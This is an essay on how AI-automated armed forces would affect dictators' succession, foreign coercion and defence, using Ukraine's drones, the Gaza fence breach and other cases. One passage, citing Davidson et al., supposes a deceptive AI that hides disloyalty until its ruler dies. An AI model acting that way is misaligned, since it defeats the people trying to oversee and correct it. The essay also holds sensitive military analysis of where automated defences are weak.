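A ruler might choose this arrangement out of fear. Dictators often avoid naming an heir because the heir would gain from their death. Many name one anyway, partly because their officials want assurance that they will keep their jobs and their lives under the next ruler. A ruler who depends on machines doesn't have to reassure them, so he has one less reason to name an heir.

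On the other hand, foreign enemies would have a strong reason to kill a ruler if the regime could not survive the ruler's death. Naming an heir would reduce this danger but make a plot at home more tempting, so the ruler's choice depends on which threat seems greater. After what happened to Maduro and Khamenei, more rulers may decide that they have more to fear from foreign enemies and name an heir.

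Ending the regime might not give the attackers what they want, either. If the robots also ran the ports and power stations, those might stop too. The United States got its oil agreements because Rodríguez was there to negotiate and her ministries still worked. A foreign government that killed the only person able to command an automated state might have to run the country itself or let it collapse.

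### Machines that follow standing orders

Iran's provincial units show that an army can keep fighting by following instructions it received before its commanders died. Machines could do this more reliably in some ways. Their instructions could be stored on thousands of separate drones, so a strike on a headquarters would not erase them, and no drone would refuse to go to its launch site. An attacker who expected this would see much less to gain from killing the ruler.

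How long such a force could last depends on supplies. A partly automated regime might last only days or weeks, because many of its technicians would stop working once the ruler was dead. A regime with automated factories and repair shops could hold out much longer if the attackers did not destroy the factories.

Iranian units apparently attacked Oman, which their government wanted to spare, even though the units were made up of people with some sense of who was a friend. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, could at least disown the attack on television. If drones with no living commander hit a neutral country, nobody would be able to apologise or call them off.

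Standing orders also make it hard to end a war. Iran signed an interim deal in June because it had officials who could decide which demands to drop. A drone with orders to shoot at foreign ships would keep shooting even if the foreign government was ready to accept everything the dead ruler had wanted.

More capable AI, like the systems Finnveden et al. describe, could avoid this problem by governing in the ruler's place. It could negotiate, run the economy and change its tactics, so killing the ruler might hardly matter. But it would have to be faithful to a dead person's wishes, with nobody left who could correct it. Davidson et al. warn that a plotter could mistake a deceptive AI for a loyal one. That warning applies here too, because a deceptive AI would have a strong reason to wait until the ruler was dead before acting against the ruler's wishes.

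### Machines that pass to an heir

An heir could take over an automated army in seconds, without having to persuade troops that he deserved the job. In Iran, by contrast, the Assembly of Experts needed about a week to elect Mojtaba, and the Guard's commanders had to campaign for him.

Automated forces would first need confirmation that the old ruler was dead before they obeyed a successor. Suppose the ruler has to send them a signal every day, and command passes to a daughter after thirty days without one. An enemy could kill the ruler and have a month to attack while nobody was in command. If the limit were one day, an enemy could depose a ruler who was alive in a bunker by jamming the signal. Mojtaba's long absence has caused confusion even among people, who can ask one another questions. The ruler could let a few trusted people confirm the death, but they could then conspire to report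 it while the ruler was still alive.

The heir also has to survive, and the strike that killed Khamenei nearly killed his eventual successor. A tiny group that ruled together could keep its members in different places, each able to take command, so that no single strike would kill them all. But if each member had a separate fleet, the survivors might fight one another for the rest, with no shared officer corps to hold them back.

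The outcome would also depend heavily on what the heir wanted. Rodríguez cooperated with the country that had seized her predecessor and was threatening to seize her. Mojtaba vowed to avenge his father, according to The Straits Times' *US seeks free Strait of Hormuz access from Iran* (2026). The heir's aims could matter even more with an automated army, because the heir would not have to persuade reluctant generals. A foreign government that expected an heir like Rodríguez would be more willing to attack, but it could be badly wrong about who would take over.

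### Machines that obey whoever holds the codes

When American soldiers captured Maduro, they did not gain control of his army, since Venezuelan officers were not going to take orders from Washington just because it had their president. Automated forces might obey a ruler's captors if all they check is a password, a fingerprint or a device the ruler carries. Raiders who took such a ruler alive could then command the whole army from abroad, and could order it to stand down or use it to hold the country.

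Others besides a foreign army might get the codes. A bodyguard could kill the ruler and take them, or an engineer could have kept a copy. The company that built the machines might have its own way in, and so might a hacker. Any of them could seize power without the soldiers that plotters have always needed, so removing the ruler might produce another automated regime under someone no foreign government had planned for.

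A ruler could make the codes harder to steal by dividing them among several people, so that an attacker who captures one of them can't command anything. But those people could then refuse to cooperate, and the ruler would again depend on others, which automation was supposed to end. The ruler could also have a false code that locks the machines when he enters it under threat. That could stop a kidnapper, but an error or a false alarm could also leave the army useless.

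The ruler could instead rely on an AI system to judge whether an order is genuine and freely given. It might detect that the voice was right but the order made no sense, or that the ruler was calling from an American ship. This would be much harder for a thief to defeat than a password. But the AI would then decide who was in charge, and in a disputed succession it might have to choose between a wounded ruler, an heir who wants to take over and an engineer with a working key.

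An outside power would struggle to learn which of these arrangements a regime had chosen. Satellite photographs of a missile battery don't show what it will do after the ruler dies. The Americans could prepare for Maduro's guards by rehearsing the raid for months, but to prepare for the aftermath in an automated regime, they would need to read its software or recruit one of the few people who wrote it.

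## What can be threatened against a ruler who needs few people?

Killing the ruler of an automated regime might leave its machines fighting with nobody to call them off, so a foreign government might prefer to keep him alive and make him order them to stop. This is coercion, and it works only if the ruler decides to give in. The economist Thomas Schelling contrasted it with brute force, which gets the attacker what it wants whatever the other side decides. *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for practitioners, treats these as Schelling's two basic categories of military force. The raid that captured Maduro was brute force, while the planes flying towards Haiti in 1994 were coercion, because General Cédras could still have refused to go.

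Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, finds that strong states succeed at coercion only about a third of the time. Byman and Waxman (2002), in *The Dynamics of Coercion*, asked why much weaker countries kept defying the United States after the Cold War, and described five ways in which pressure can make a government concede. The attacker can turn the ruler's supporters against him, stir up popular unrest, threaten the leaders personally, weaken the whole country, or convince the government that it can't win militarily. Automation would affect the first two most, because they work only against a ruler who needs people.

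### Turning supporters against the ruler

Most dictators rely on officers, party bosses and businessmen. If an attacker hurts these people enough, they may press the ruler to give in, or replace him. In the 1999 war over Kosovo, for example, NATO bombed some businesses that belonged to associates of the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević.

This is difficult even against an ordinary dictator. Downes and O'Rourke, in *The Regime Change Temptation in Venezuela*, argue that an army is unlikely to stage a coup while it is fighting a foreign enemy. They add that the people who run Maduro's security forces have good reason to defend the system when it is in danger, because they owe it their jobs and privileges.

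A fully automated regime would have almost no supporters whom a foreign government could turn against the ruler, but each of the few left, perhaps two co-rulers and an engineer, would matter far more than a Venezuelan general did. In August 2025 the Trump administration doubled its reward for Maduro to $50 million, and it still had to send soldiers to capture him. A general who wanted the money would have needed other officers to help him or not interfere. An engineer who could lock the ruler out of his own machines might need nobody's help, so the same reward could achieve more if a foreign government could get the offer to the right person.

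If a tiny group ruled together, a foreign government could also try to divide them by promising immunity to the first member who handed over control. Each member would know that the others had received the same offer. The group could protect itself by requiring everyone's consent for any important command, but one stubborn or frightened member could then paralyse the regime.

### Stirring up the population

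An attacker can also try to make life so hard that ordinary people rise against their government. In *Bombing to Win* (1996), the political scientist Robert Pape studied air campaigns from the world wars to the 1991 Gulf War and found that punishing civilians from the air rarely works. Bombed people tend to become angrier with the attacker than with their own government, or too busy surviving to organise a revolt. Pape argues that even in Japan in 1945, the leaders surrendered because they could no longer defend the home islands against invasion, and that the burning of Japanese cities mattered much less.

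Milder pressure can backfire in the same way. *Optimal Compellence* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2023) models a foreign power that can either hurt a leader directly or impose a trade embargo in the hope of an uprising. In the model, citizens don't rise up if they think the leader is defending them against a hostile foreigner. An attacker can arm rebels instead, but in O'Rourke's study of 64 covert American attempts at regime change during the Cold War, support for foreign dissidents brought down the government in only about 10% of cases.

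Foreign threats can make a dictator safer. *Autocratic Stability in the Shadow of Foreign Threats* (Di Lonardo, Sun and Tyson, 2020) models an autocrat who faces both a domestic opposition and a foreign enemy. If the opposition and the enemy have similar aims, the autocrat responds to the foreign threat by spending more on security at home, which also makes a rebellion harder. If their aims differ, the opposition may not rebel for fear that a foreign army will exploit the chaos. A ruler with automated forces could increase security at home more easily than most, since he could add guards without worrying that they would later join a plot.

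Uprisings usually succeed when strikers bring the economy to a halt or when soldiers refuse to shoot. In 2019 the United States backed an uprising against Maduro, and it collapsed because the army stayed loyal. Strikes would still put some pressure on a ruler who had automated only the army. If machines also did the strikers' jobs, a foreign government could starve the entire population without putting any pressure on the ruler.

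### Weakening the country

The attacker can also damage the whole economy through sanctions, a blockade or the bombing of power stations. This doesn't require anyone to rebel. The ruler gives in because he wants a functioning country or needs its output to stay in power.

Dictators often pass the hardship caused by foreign pressure on to the people they need least. An automated ruler could pass on nearly all of it. Suppose his machines and the factories that repair them use a tenth of the country's electricity. An attacker who destroyed half the country's generating capacity would black out homes and hospitals, but the ruler would still have five times as much power as his forces needed.

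The ruler would be more exposed if he had automated the whole economy, because a few large factories and data centres might then use most of the electricity. Buying parts abroad would also expose him, because drones can't fly without motors, whereas soldiers can keep fighting for a while in worn-out boots. An attacker would therefore do better to look for the few things the machines can't do without than to make the country poorer in general.

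### Convincing the ruler that he will lose

Pape found that bombing coerces best when it shows a government that its military plan will fail. He contrasts two American campaigns against North Vietnam. From 1965 to 1968 the communists were mostly fighting a guerrilla war that needed few supplies, and bombing the North didn't change their minds. In 1972 the North attacked with tanks and heavy artillery, which needed a steady flow of fuel and ammunition. American aircraft could cut that flow, and the North became more willing to compromise.

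Automated forces look more like the army of 1972 because they need electricity, parts and communications. This kind of pressure doesn't depend on supporters or a restless population, so automation wouldn't weaken it much. Its success would depend on how good the defences were.

Coercion can turn into brute force, however. In *Air Power as a Coercive Instrument*, an earlier book with Eric Larson, Byman and Waxman stress that governments often make this shift when the enemy resists. An attacker might begin by destroying a tenth of a drone fleet to show the ruler that resistance is futile, then find that it has to destroy the rest.

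### Telling a ruler to step down

A ruler with automated forces can still be killed, so a threat against his life could frighten him. But the threat helps an attacker only if the ruler believes he can save himself by doing what the attacker wants, and the attacker may want him to give up power.

Threats of force have sometimes made leaders resign. Downes and O'Rourke, writing in October 2025 as American ships gathered near Venezuela, say such threats have worked only against tiny states facing a great power that could overwhelm them by land. In 1940 Stalin removed the leaders of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania by threatening to invade. The United States has succeeded only against nearly defenceless countries, such as Nicaragua in 1909–10. It failed to make Saddam Hussein or Muammar Gaddafi step down, and it has never removed a foreign leader through air power alone.

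Maduro also stayed put. Jammeh and Cédras gave in, and both led very weak countries, although the neighbours who threatened Jammeh were not great powers. The few successes involved countries that were small, poorly armed and easy to reach, so it is hard to tell which of these conditions matters. If size matters only because small countries usually have weak armies, a small automated regime with strong defences would be harder to coerce than one would expect from its population.

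According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, Saddam believed before the 2003 invasion that the United States would attack, and still refused to give in. Haun's *Coercion, Survival, and War* (2015) offers an explanation. Strong states sometimes demand so much that conceding would itself threaten the weaker side's survival. A ruler in that position has little reason to concede, however believable the threat is.

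### Why weak states refuse smaller demands too

A foreign government could let the ruler keep power and demand only that he give up half his drones or open his bases to inspectors. Weak states often reject limited demands like these too. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) argues that they do so partly to protect their reputation. A government that gives in once may look easy to coerce, and so has to expect further demands.

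In Sechser's model of crisis bargaining, the stronger state can compensate the weaker one for the damage that conceding does to its reputation, by asking for less or offering something in return. If the stronger state judges that damage correctly, even a target that cares about its reputation will accept. But military strength makes the stronger state more likely to underestimate the damage and offer too little.

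Sechser's example is the Soviet Union's dispute with Finland in 1939. The Soviets wanted Finnish land near Leningrad and offered about twice as much land elsewhere in exchange. The Finns refused, and the Soviets invaded. A model and one case can show how a weak country can have a sensible reason to risk a war it will probably lose, but not how often this happens.

The argument fits an automated regime well if the outside power demands partial disarmament. A ruler who gave up half his drones would look weak and be less able to resist the next demand. The argument fits a demand for resignation less well, because a ruler who has left office has no more territory or weapons to give away and worries mainly about what will happen to him.

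### How fear for his life can make a ruler fight on

Losing office is often far worse for a dictator than for a prime minister. The political scientist Hein Goemans argued in *War and Punishment* (2000) that this affects when leaders agree to end wars. A ruler who expects prison or death after even a moderate defeat has little more to lose from a disastrous one, so he may keep fighting for a small chance of victory, as Goemans thinks Germany's leaders did in the First World War.

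Domestic enemies make it harder for a ruler to back down. In *Three Lessons from the History of Foreign-Imposed Regime Change*, Willard-Foster draws on a study of 133 such changes over more than two centuries. She argues that weak leaders can't safely make concessions, because their rivals at home may attack as soon as they do. Foreign governments then decide that overthrowing such a leader would be easier than persuading him. The chance of foreign-imposed regime change was 112% higher for leaders who had at least two predecessors removed by a coup, rebellion or other irregular means within the previous ten years. Panama's Manuel Noriega, for example, couldn't agree to American demands for elections without losing influence, and the United States invaded in December 1989.

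Personalist rulers also tend to take more risks in disputes. Jessica Weeks found in *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014) that they start more conflicts than dictators who answer to a party, lose more of their wars, and are less likely to lose office after a defeat. They have fewer colleagues who can punish them for a bad decision, and their subordinates are often afraid to tell them bad news. A ruler with automated forces might have no such colleagues. AI advisers could give him franker forecasts than frightened generals would, unless he had trained them to agree with him.

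### Offers of exile and immunity

A foreign government can make leaving more attractive by promising the ruler safety, as ECOWAS did for Jammeh. Cédras went to Panama in 1994, and the United States agreed to rent the houses he left in Haiti.

The ruler has to weigh such a promise against the chance that it will be broken. Suppose he values staying in power at 100, safe exile at 40, and prison or death at 0. If he fully trusts the promise, he should leave once his chance of surviving in power falls below 40%. If he gives the promise only a 50% chance of holding, exile is worth 20 to him, so he should stay until his chance of surviving in power falls below 20%. Doubts about the promise could therefore keep him fighting long after it was clear that he would probably lose.

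Such doubts are reasonable. Liberia's president Charles Taylor accepted asylum in Nigeria in 2003, but Nigeria gave him up three years later, and an international court eventually sentenced him to 50 years in prison. Work by the political scientist Daniel Krcmaric suggests that cases like this affect other rulers. Rulers responsible for atrocities were about as likely as others to go into exile before 1998, when British police arrested Chile's former dictator Augusto Pinochet in London, but they have been much less likely to since then.

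Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, point out that coercion works only if the target believes that it will suffer if it refuses and won't if it complies. More power makes the threat more believable but the promise less so, because a state that can easily hurt the ruler now can also do it after the ruler complies. Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma. A reputation for restraint can make the promise more believable, and so can keeping control over allies who might attack the ruler anyway.

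Noriega turned down American offers because he couldn't trust them to last once he was out of office. Gaddafi's example would trouble a ruler who was asked only to disarm. Gaddafi gave up his nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him.

A ruler whose power rests on automated forces would find these promises especially hard to trust. Many dictators keep some power after they step down, which makes it risky to break a deal with them. Pinochet left the presidency in 1990 but commanded Chile's army for another eight years, so Chile's new government had to be careful about prosecuting him. A ruler who hands over his machines would lose nearly all his power, and no officers or party members would object if his successors put him on trial.

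To protect himself after leaving power, a ruler could keep a secret way to regain control of the automated forces. But the new government would suspect this and have a strong reason to arrest or kill him. A foreign patron might protect him more reliably. Russia took in Syria's Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and it has a reason to protect him because its other clients will notice how it treats him. Finnveden and colleagues imagine AI systems that enforce treaties between states. Such systems might one day guard an exile too, if he and his enemies could both trust the software.

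### Might a lone ruler be easier to coerce?

There is a serious argument that a ruler with automated forces would be easier to coerce than all this suggests. A foreign government would have to frighten or reward only him, and if he agreed, nobody could overrule him. Other dictators need their supporters to go along. After Robert Mugabe lost the first round of Zimbabwe's 2008 election, his generals reportedly talked him out of conceding. They had their own reasons to fear a new government, and an offer of exile for Mugabe alone would not have helped them. A ruler with no generals could accept such an offer immediately, without anyone else's agreement.

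Compensating the ruler would also be cheap. Sechser's model suggests that a strong state can get what it demands by paying for it, and satisfying one person costs much less than satisfying an army.

Willard-Foster's research also supports the argument, though she doesn't discuss automation. If weak rulers refuse to compromise because their domestic enemies would attack, a ruler whom nobody at home can overthrow should be freer to compromise. He could release prisoners or sign away an oil field without worrying about looking weak. Even Maduro, who did have that worry, reportedly offered in 2025 to open Venezuela's oil and gold projects to American companies and cut its contracts with Chinese, Iranian and Russian firms.

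The argument is convincing for concessions that leave the ruler in power. It is weaker for demands that he leave, because if he has nobody else to consult, nobody else can push him out. An ordinary dictator's generals may save themselves by abandoning him, as Jammeh's army chief did. In an automated regime, the decision would depend on the ruler's nerve alone. A ruler who mainly wanted to be rich and safe might leave quickly, while one who expected AI to keep him in power for life would be giving up much more than Jammeh did.

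A foreign government would therefore probably find it easier to get the ruler to promise better behaviour than to resign. He could keep that promise while he was weak and use the time to build more machines.

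## Could automated defences stop an attack?

A ruler who used that time to build machines would want them to make an attack look hopeless, which is deterrence by denial. Whether they could stop one depends on the kind of attack and who launches it. The best evidence comes from Ukraine, where drones now cause most of the casualties, and from the border of the Gaza Strip, where Hamas broke through an expensive electronic barrier in a single morning.

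### How the parts of a defence depend on one another

American planners divide military command into three steps, "sense, make sense, and act" (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). In an automated defence, sensors such as cameras, radars and microphones detect an intruder. A communications network carries their data to software that decides whether the intruder is a threat and which weapon to use. The network then carries the order to the weapon. To keep this up for more than a few days, the defence also needs stocks of ammunition, batteries and spare machines, and workshops for repairs.

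An attacker can disable a gun without hitting it, by breaking the camera it relies on or cutting the link that carries the picture to the gun. Destroying repair workshops also weakens the defences, but more slowly. The Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, warns that without repair crews near the front, ground robots become "disposable, one-shot systems" and units quickly use up their stocks of them.

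Designers can make the parts less dependent on one another, for example by putting the decision software on each drone. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* summarises a CSIS report which found that Ukrainian drones hit their target 70 to 80% of the time when they steer themselves over the last stretch, compared with 10 to 20% when a pilot steers them all the way. This is mainly because jamming the radio link no longer protects the target. The guidance module costs $50 to $100. But a drone that has lost its link can't receive new orders, so the ruler gives up some control over it.

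Cheap sensors also help, because an attacker has to destroy many of them to open a gap. Ukraine listens for drones with microphone stations that cost about $500 each and can hear a drone up to 4.8 kilometres away. Each station therefore covers about 72 square kilometres. The network covers roughly 20,000 square kilometres, which would take a theoretical minimum of 280 stations. Even three times that many would cost less than half a million dollars.

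However, extra machines don't protect against the shared flaws that Davidson and colleagues warn about. A thousand identical drones may be easier to defeat than a hundred drones of ten different kinds, because one flaw could affect all thousand.

### What drones and robots have done in Ukraine

Ukraine's defence ministry counted 302,000 Russian soldiers killed or severely wounded by drones between January and 25 October 2026. ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) gives monthly totals of about 26,000 to 34,000. *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (Rushton, 2026) attributes 32,739 of September's 46,230 Russian casualties, or about 70%, to drones. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov put drones' share of battlefield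 strikes at over 95%. This isn't comparable with their share of casualties, since many strikes hit vehicles or buildings.

All these numbers come from one side in the war. Ukraine checks each strike on video, but verified kills earn units points towards equipment, so units have a reason to claim as many as possible. Ukraine's official counts also don't always agree. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, notes that the General Staff's tally is only 3,213 since 2022. Still, the drones' effect on Russian tactics is hard to dispute. They can hit almost anything that moves within about 20 kilometres of the front, and Russia has largely stopped using tanks in assaults.

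Russia has kept attacking, though, sending more soldiers even as it lost roughly 30,000 a month to Ukraine's drones. A government that only wanted to restore a neighbour's elected president would probably give up much sooner.

Ground robots play a smaller part in the fighting, although Ukraine uses them more every month. According to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*, they carried out 203,019 supply and evacuation missions between January and November 2026. The November total of 31,769 was more than four times January's. Most of their work is transport, and Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, reports that combat makes up only 2% of their tasks in the 3rd Assault Brigade, one of the heaviest users.

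In the best-known case of a robot holding ground, a tracked vehicle with a machine gun guarded a crossroads for 45 days in the summer of 2025, and no Ukrainian died there. Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault for six weeks* (2026) explains that drones overhead spotted approaching Russians and an operator about 10 kilometres away fired the gun. The robot withdrew to cover every evening, according to Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks*, and Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* adds that it needed maintenance and ammunition every 48 hours.

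Robots have also taken ground. In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position without infantry, and that the Russians there had surrendered. A Ukrainian military analyst quoted in The Moscow Times' *Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots* (2026) said it was probably a small, secondary position.

A much larger attempt failed in the autumn. Russian sources reported that 28 armed ground robots attacked near the town of Lyman, two with automatic grenade launchers, 18 with anti-tank weapons and eight filled with explosives (Defense Express, *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*). Russian flying drones defeated them. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, thinks the next group might get through, because Ukraine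 is building ground robots by the tens of thousands. But the defending drones' success that day is encouraging for a ruler who wants to keep invaders out.

### How many people the machines still need

A ruler who relied on drones and robots like Ukraine's would still need an army. Bidochko writes that each additional drone generally requires another operator, and quotes a manufacturer's estimate that at most 1% of the systems in combat are truly autonomous. To keep 1,000 drones and robots working around the clock, with one operator per machine and three shifts a day, a regime would need 3,000 operators, which is more than the highest estimate of Jammeh's whole army. It would also need mechanics. The Modern War Institute reports that Ukrainian brigades keep workshops of ten to twelve people in their drone battalions.

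Remotely operated robots reduce the number of soldiers who die, but RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) points out that they don't drastically reduce the number of personnel an army needs. Fewer deaths are the main benefit for a democracy short of soldiers. A dictator who wants to stop depending on people gains much less, because 3,000 operators could refuse to fight just as Jammeh's soldiers did.

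Some tasks still need infantry. The Atlantic Council notes that when small groups of Russians slip into a town, soldiers have to clear the buildings and hold them. Robots on wheels or tracks also can't cross much of the ground that a person can climb or wade through. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reports that Brigadier General Andriy Biletskyi, who commands one of the Ukrainian corps that uses robots most, expected them to cut the need for frontline infantry by up to 30% by the end of 2026. He thought the cut might later reach 80%, which would still leave a fifth of the infantry.

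The machines are becoming more independent, however. In November a Ukrainian robot drove itself almost 20 kilometres along a route that soldiers had scanned with a laser. This left the crew free to watch for mines and Russian drones, according to Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*. Katola (2026), in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*, reports a manufacturer's account of a 17-hour journey along the front with AI driving. If one person could supervise ten machines instead of one, 300 operators could replace the 3,000, and a ruler might find that many reliable people among relatives and old friends.

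A ruthless ruler might also allow more autonomy than Ukraine does. Ukrainian forces keep a person in charge of decisions to shoot, partly because children and elderly people still live near the front. A dictator could declare a border strip empty and let machines fire at anything that moved there. So Ukraine's practice understates what such a ruler could do with today's technology.

### Why the Gaza fence failed

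Israel completed a new barrier around the Gaza Strip in December 2021 for 3.5 billion shekels (about $1 billion). Most of the money went on an underground wall against tunnels. The section above ground had a fence, cameras, radars, heat sensors and towers with machine guns that soldiers fired by remote control. Israel stationed fewer troops behind the fence because it seemed so strong, according to Globes' *Israel's defense undone by reliance on technology*.

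Hamas began its attack on the morning of 7 October 2023 with rockets, which sent Israeli soldiers into their shelters. Rubin and Morris report in *How Hamas broke through Israel’s border defenses during Oct. 7 attack* that snipers shot out cameras while more than 100 small drones attacked the towers. Fighters then came through the fence at about 30 points, using bulldozers, trucks and motorcycles, and stormed at least seven military posts. The attack killed more than 1,200 people, most of them civilians.

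The first losses quickly disabled much of the remaining defences. The sensors and cameras sent their data to command posts through a line of cell towers, according to CSIS's *Experts React*, so damage to the network could cut off cameras that still worked. At the regional command centre near Re'im, the attackers destroyed antennas and the equipment that ran the fence sensors. Soldiers killed some attackers with the remote guns, but hundreds more arrived within minutes. The army took an hour and a half to report that a combined attack was under way.

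The back-up systems were not working either. Three observation balloons had broken down weeks earlier, and the army had put off repairing them until after the holidays. The equipment for jamming hostile drones also failed, for reasons that were still unknown a month later.

The base at Zikim, in the north, fared better. Its troops belonged to a separate command whose communications survived, so an officer could call his colonel, who raced to the base and repelled the attack, though seven of his soldiers died. This is a small piece of evidence that separate networks can keep an attacker's local success from causing a general collapse.

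The Times of Israel's *Years of subterfuge, high-tech barrier paralyzed* blames over-reliance on remote-controlled cameras and weapons, but that is only part of the explanation. Israeli lookouts had repeatedly reported armed men training near the fence and studying it for weak spots, and their superiors did not act. A researcher told Globes that the designers had been thinking of people with ladders and had not expected an enemy to fly over the fence or drive heavy machinery through it. The barrier might have held if the lookouts' superiors had acted on the warnings, or if it had been designed for this kind of attack.

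For an automated regime, the most worrying feature of Hamas's attack is its low cost. The group had no air force and used drones that anyone could buy online. It had years to study towers that stood in plain sight, and it found the few parts on which the rest of the system depended. A foreign army with satellites and hackers could study a ruler's defences in far more detail.

Guns that could choose their own targets might have done better, since they would not have needed a soldier in a control room. But Israel recovered because it had a large army elsewhere, including reservists who drove south without waiting for orders. A ruler without soldiers would need a second force of machines, on a different network, authorised to move towards the fighting when the first force stopped responding.

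### Plans for NATO's border and the Taiwan Strait

NATO plans something like this on a much larger scale. In July 2025 General Christopher Donahue, who commanded the US Army in Europe, announced an "Eastern Flank Deterrence Line" that would begin in the Baltic states and link members' sensors and weapons through shared software. In January 2026 Thomas Lowin, a German general at NATO's land headquarters, told the newspaper *Welt am Sonntag* that an invader would first have to cross a largely automated zone of sensors, armed drones, ground robots and air defences. NATO hoped to have it working by the end of 2027. People would still decide when to use lethal weapons.

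The American idea for defending Taiwan is to fill the Taiwan Strait with drones if China invades. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Pacific, told the *Washington Post* in 2024 that he wanted to turn the strait into an "unmanned hellscape". An invasion fleet would have to cross at least 130 kilometres of open water, where ships have nowhere to hide from flying drones, robot boats and small submarines. The Pentagon's Replicator programme was meant to provide thousands of cheap autonomous systems by August 2025, but press reports at the time put the number delivered in the hundreds.

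Neither plan has been tested in combat. They show what professional soldiers think machines can do, and both use machines to gain time. NATO would use the delay to bring up its troops. Paparo wanted to make the Chinese forces miserable for a month so that the rest of the American forces could arrive. An automated regime would have no such reinforcements unless a patron sent them. Its machines would have to win the battle or hold out until the attacker lost patience.

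Geography would help some rulers more than others. An island or a country with one usable mountain road could concentrate its machines where an invader has to pass. A country with long, flat borders would have to spread them out, as Israel did along the fence, and an attacker could choose where to break through.

### When cheap drones exhaust expensive defences

In military usage, the cost exchange compares what an attacker spends on a weapon with what a defender spends to stop it. Suppose, using invented but realistic prices, that an attacker sends 100 drones a night at $40,000 each, for a total of $4 million. The defender fires one $1 million missile at each drone and so spends $100 million, 25 times as much as the attacker. If 80% of the missiles hit, 20 drones still get through.

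The defender may be right to fire anyway. If each drone would do $2 million of damage, shooting down 80 out of 100 saves $160 million. But the defender can do this only while it has missiles. If it starts with 1,000, fires 100 a night and receives ten new ones a day, its stock is almost gone after eleven nights. From then on it can fire only the ten that arrive each day. These stop eight drones, so 92 get through every night instead of 20.

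If the defender ran out of missiles, the damage would extend beyond its air defences, because the 92 drones could then hit radars, power stations and the missile factory. An attacker therefore has a reason to send cheap drones first and keep its best weapons until the defender's stock is low.

Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, is among the world's most successful air defences. On 7 October 2023 it intercepted 90% of incoming projectiles but was "stretched to the limit", according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Guard down*. Five years earlier, the Israeli general Eran Ortal had warned that Iron Dome was so expensive to run that it was a poor basis for a policy of repeated rounds of fighting.

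Cheaper interceptors can reverse the calculation. Ukraine now sends small drones to ram or blow up larger ones. Suppose each interceptor costs $5,000 and has an even chance of hitting. Sending two at each of 100 incoming drones would stop three quarters of the attack and cost $1 million a night, against the attacker's $4 million. That would give the attacker a reason to build faster drones that are harder to catch, as Russia has done by fitting jet engines. Ukraine shoots down 80% of these, according to *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026), though its commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, called the remaining 20% "a bloody awful situation".

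On the ground, the side with the cheaper drones has the cost advantage. A small drone worth a few hundred dollars can destroy a tank worth millions, which would help a regime facing an armoured invasion, but it can also destroy the regime's own robots. According to the trade site Robot Today, a typical Ukrainian supply robot costs $15,800 to $18,400 and lasts seven or eight trips. One brigade reported losing two to five ground robots a day. If a ruler had ten brigades and each lost robots at that rate, a stock of 1,000 would last 20 to 50 days.

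Ukraine can bear such losses because it keeps buying more robots. It ordered over 22,000 ground robots in the first seven months of 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots*. More than 200 Ukrainian companies supply them, foreign governments help pay for them, and foreign factories make many of the parts. Ukraine's robots and drones also rely heavily on Starlink, an American company's satellite network. A regime that most of the world wanted to remove might have none of this. It would have to stockpile enough machines for the whole war, or build its own supply chain and satellites.

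### Why dictators weaken their own armies

Many dictators could have had stronger armies than they did. The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge explains why in *The Dictator's Army* (2015), which compares how North and South Vietnam fought, and how Iran and Iraq fought each other in the 1980s. An army that can defeat a foreign invader can usually also overthrow its own government, so rulers who fear a coup more than an invasion take steps that make the army less dangerous to them but worse at fighting. Political scientists call this coup-proofing.

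Talmadge finds the damage in four areas. The ruler promotes officers for loyalty instead of skill. He restricts training, because large exercises put armed units close together under ambitious commanders. He keeps decisions at the top, so officers can't react when a battle changes. And he discourages units from sharing information, because officers could use the same contacts to plot against him. An army run this way struggles to combine infantry, tanks, artillery and aircraft, even if it has plenty of each.

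Iraq is the most striking case in Talmadge's study because the same ruler first restricted his army and then loosened his control over part of it. Saddam Hussein's army performed badly for most of the war with Iran despite having better equipment. After serious defeats in 1986, Saddam came to fear losing the war more than he feared his generals. He let parts of the army, especially the Republican Guard, train properly and gave their commanders more freedom. In 1988 those units won a series of battles against Iran. Iraq's population and weapons hadn't changed enough in two years to account for this, which makes Talmadge's explanation persuasive. But her study covers only four countries, so it's hard to say how large the effect is elsewhere.

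Cronyism and neglect had weakened Venezuela's air defences by January 2026. This looks like a recent case of a ruler's fear of a coup undermining his forces, but poverty and corruption can ruin an army even without that fear.

Machines that reliably obeyed the ruler would free him from this choice. He could give them the best weapons, let them practise together every week and station them next to the palace. He could let them share everything they detected without risking a conspiracy, and let their software make decisions locally without a general becoming a hero. Ukrainian officers told Bidochko that robots and a shared live picture of the battlefield let junior commanders act without waiting for approval from above. A ruler who fears his officers tries to prevent that kind of independence, but he would not need to prevent it in obedient machines.

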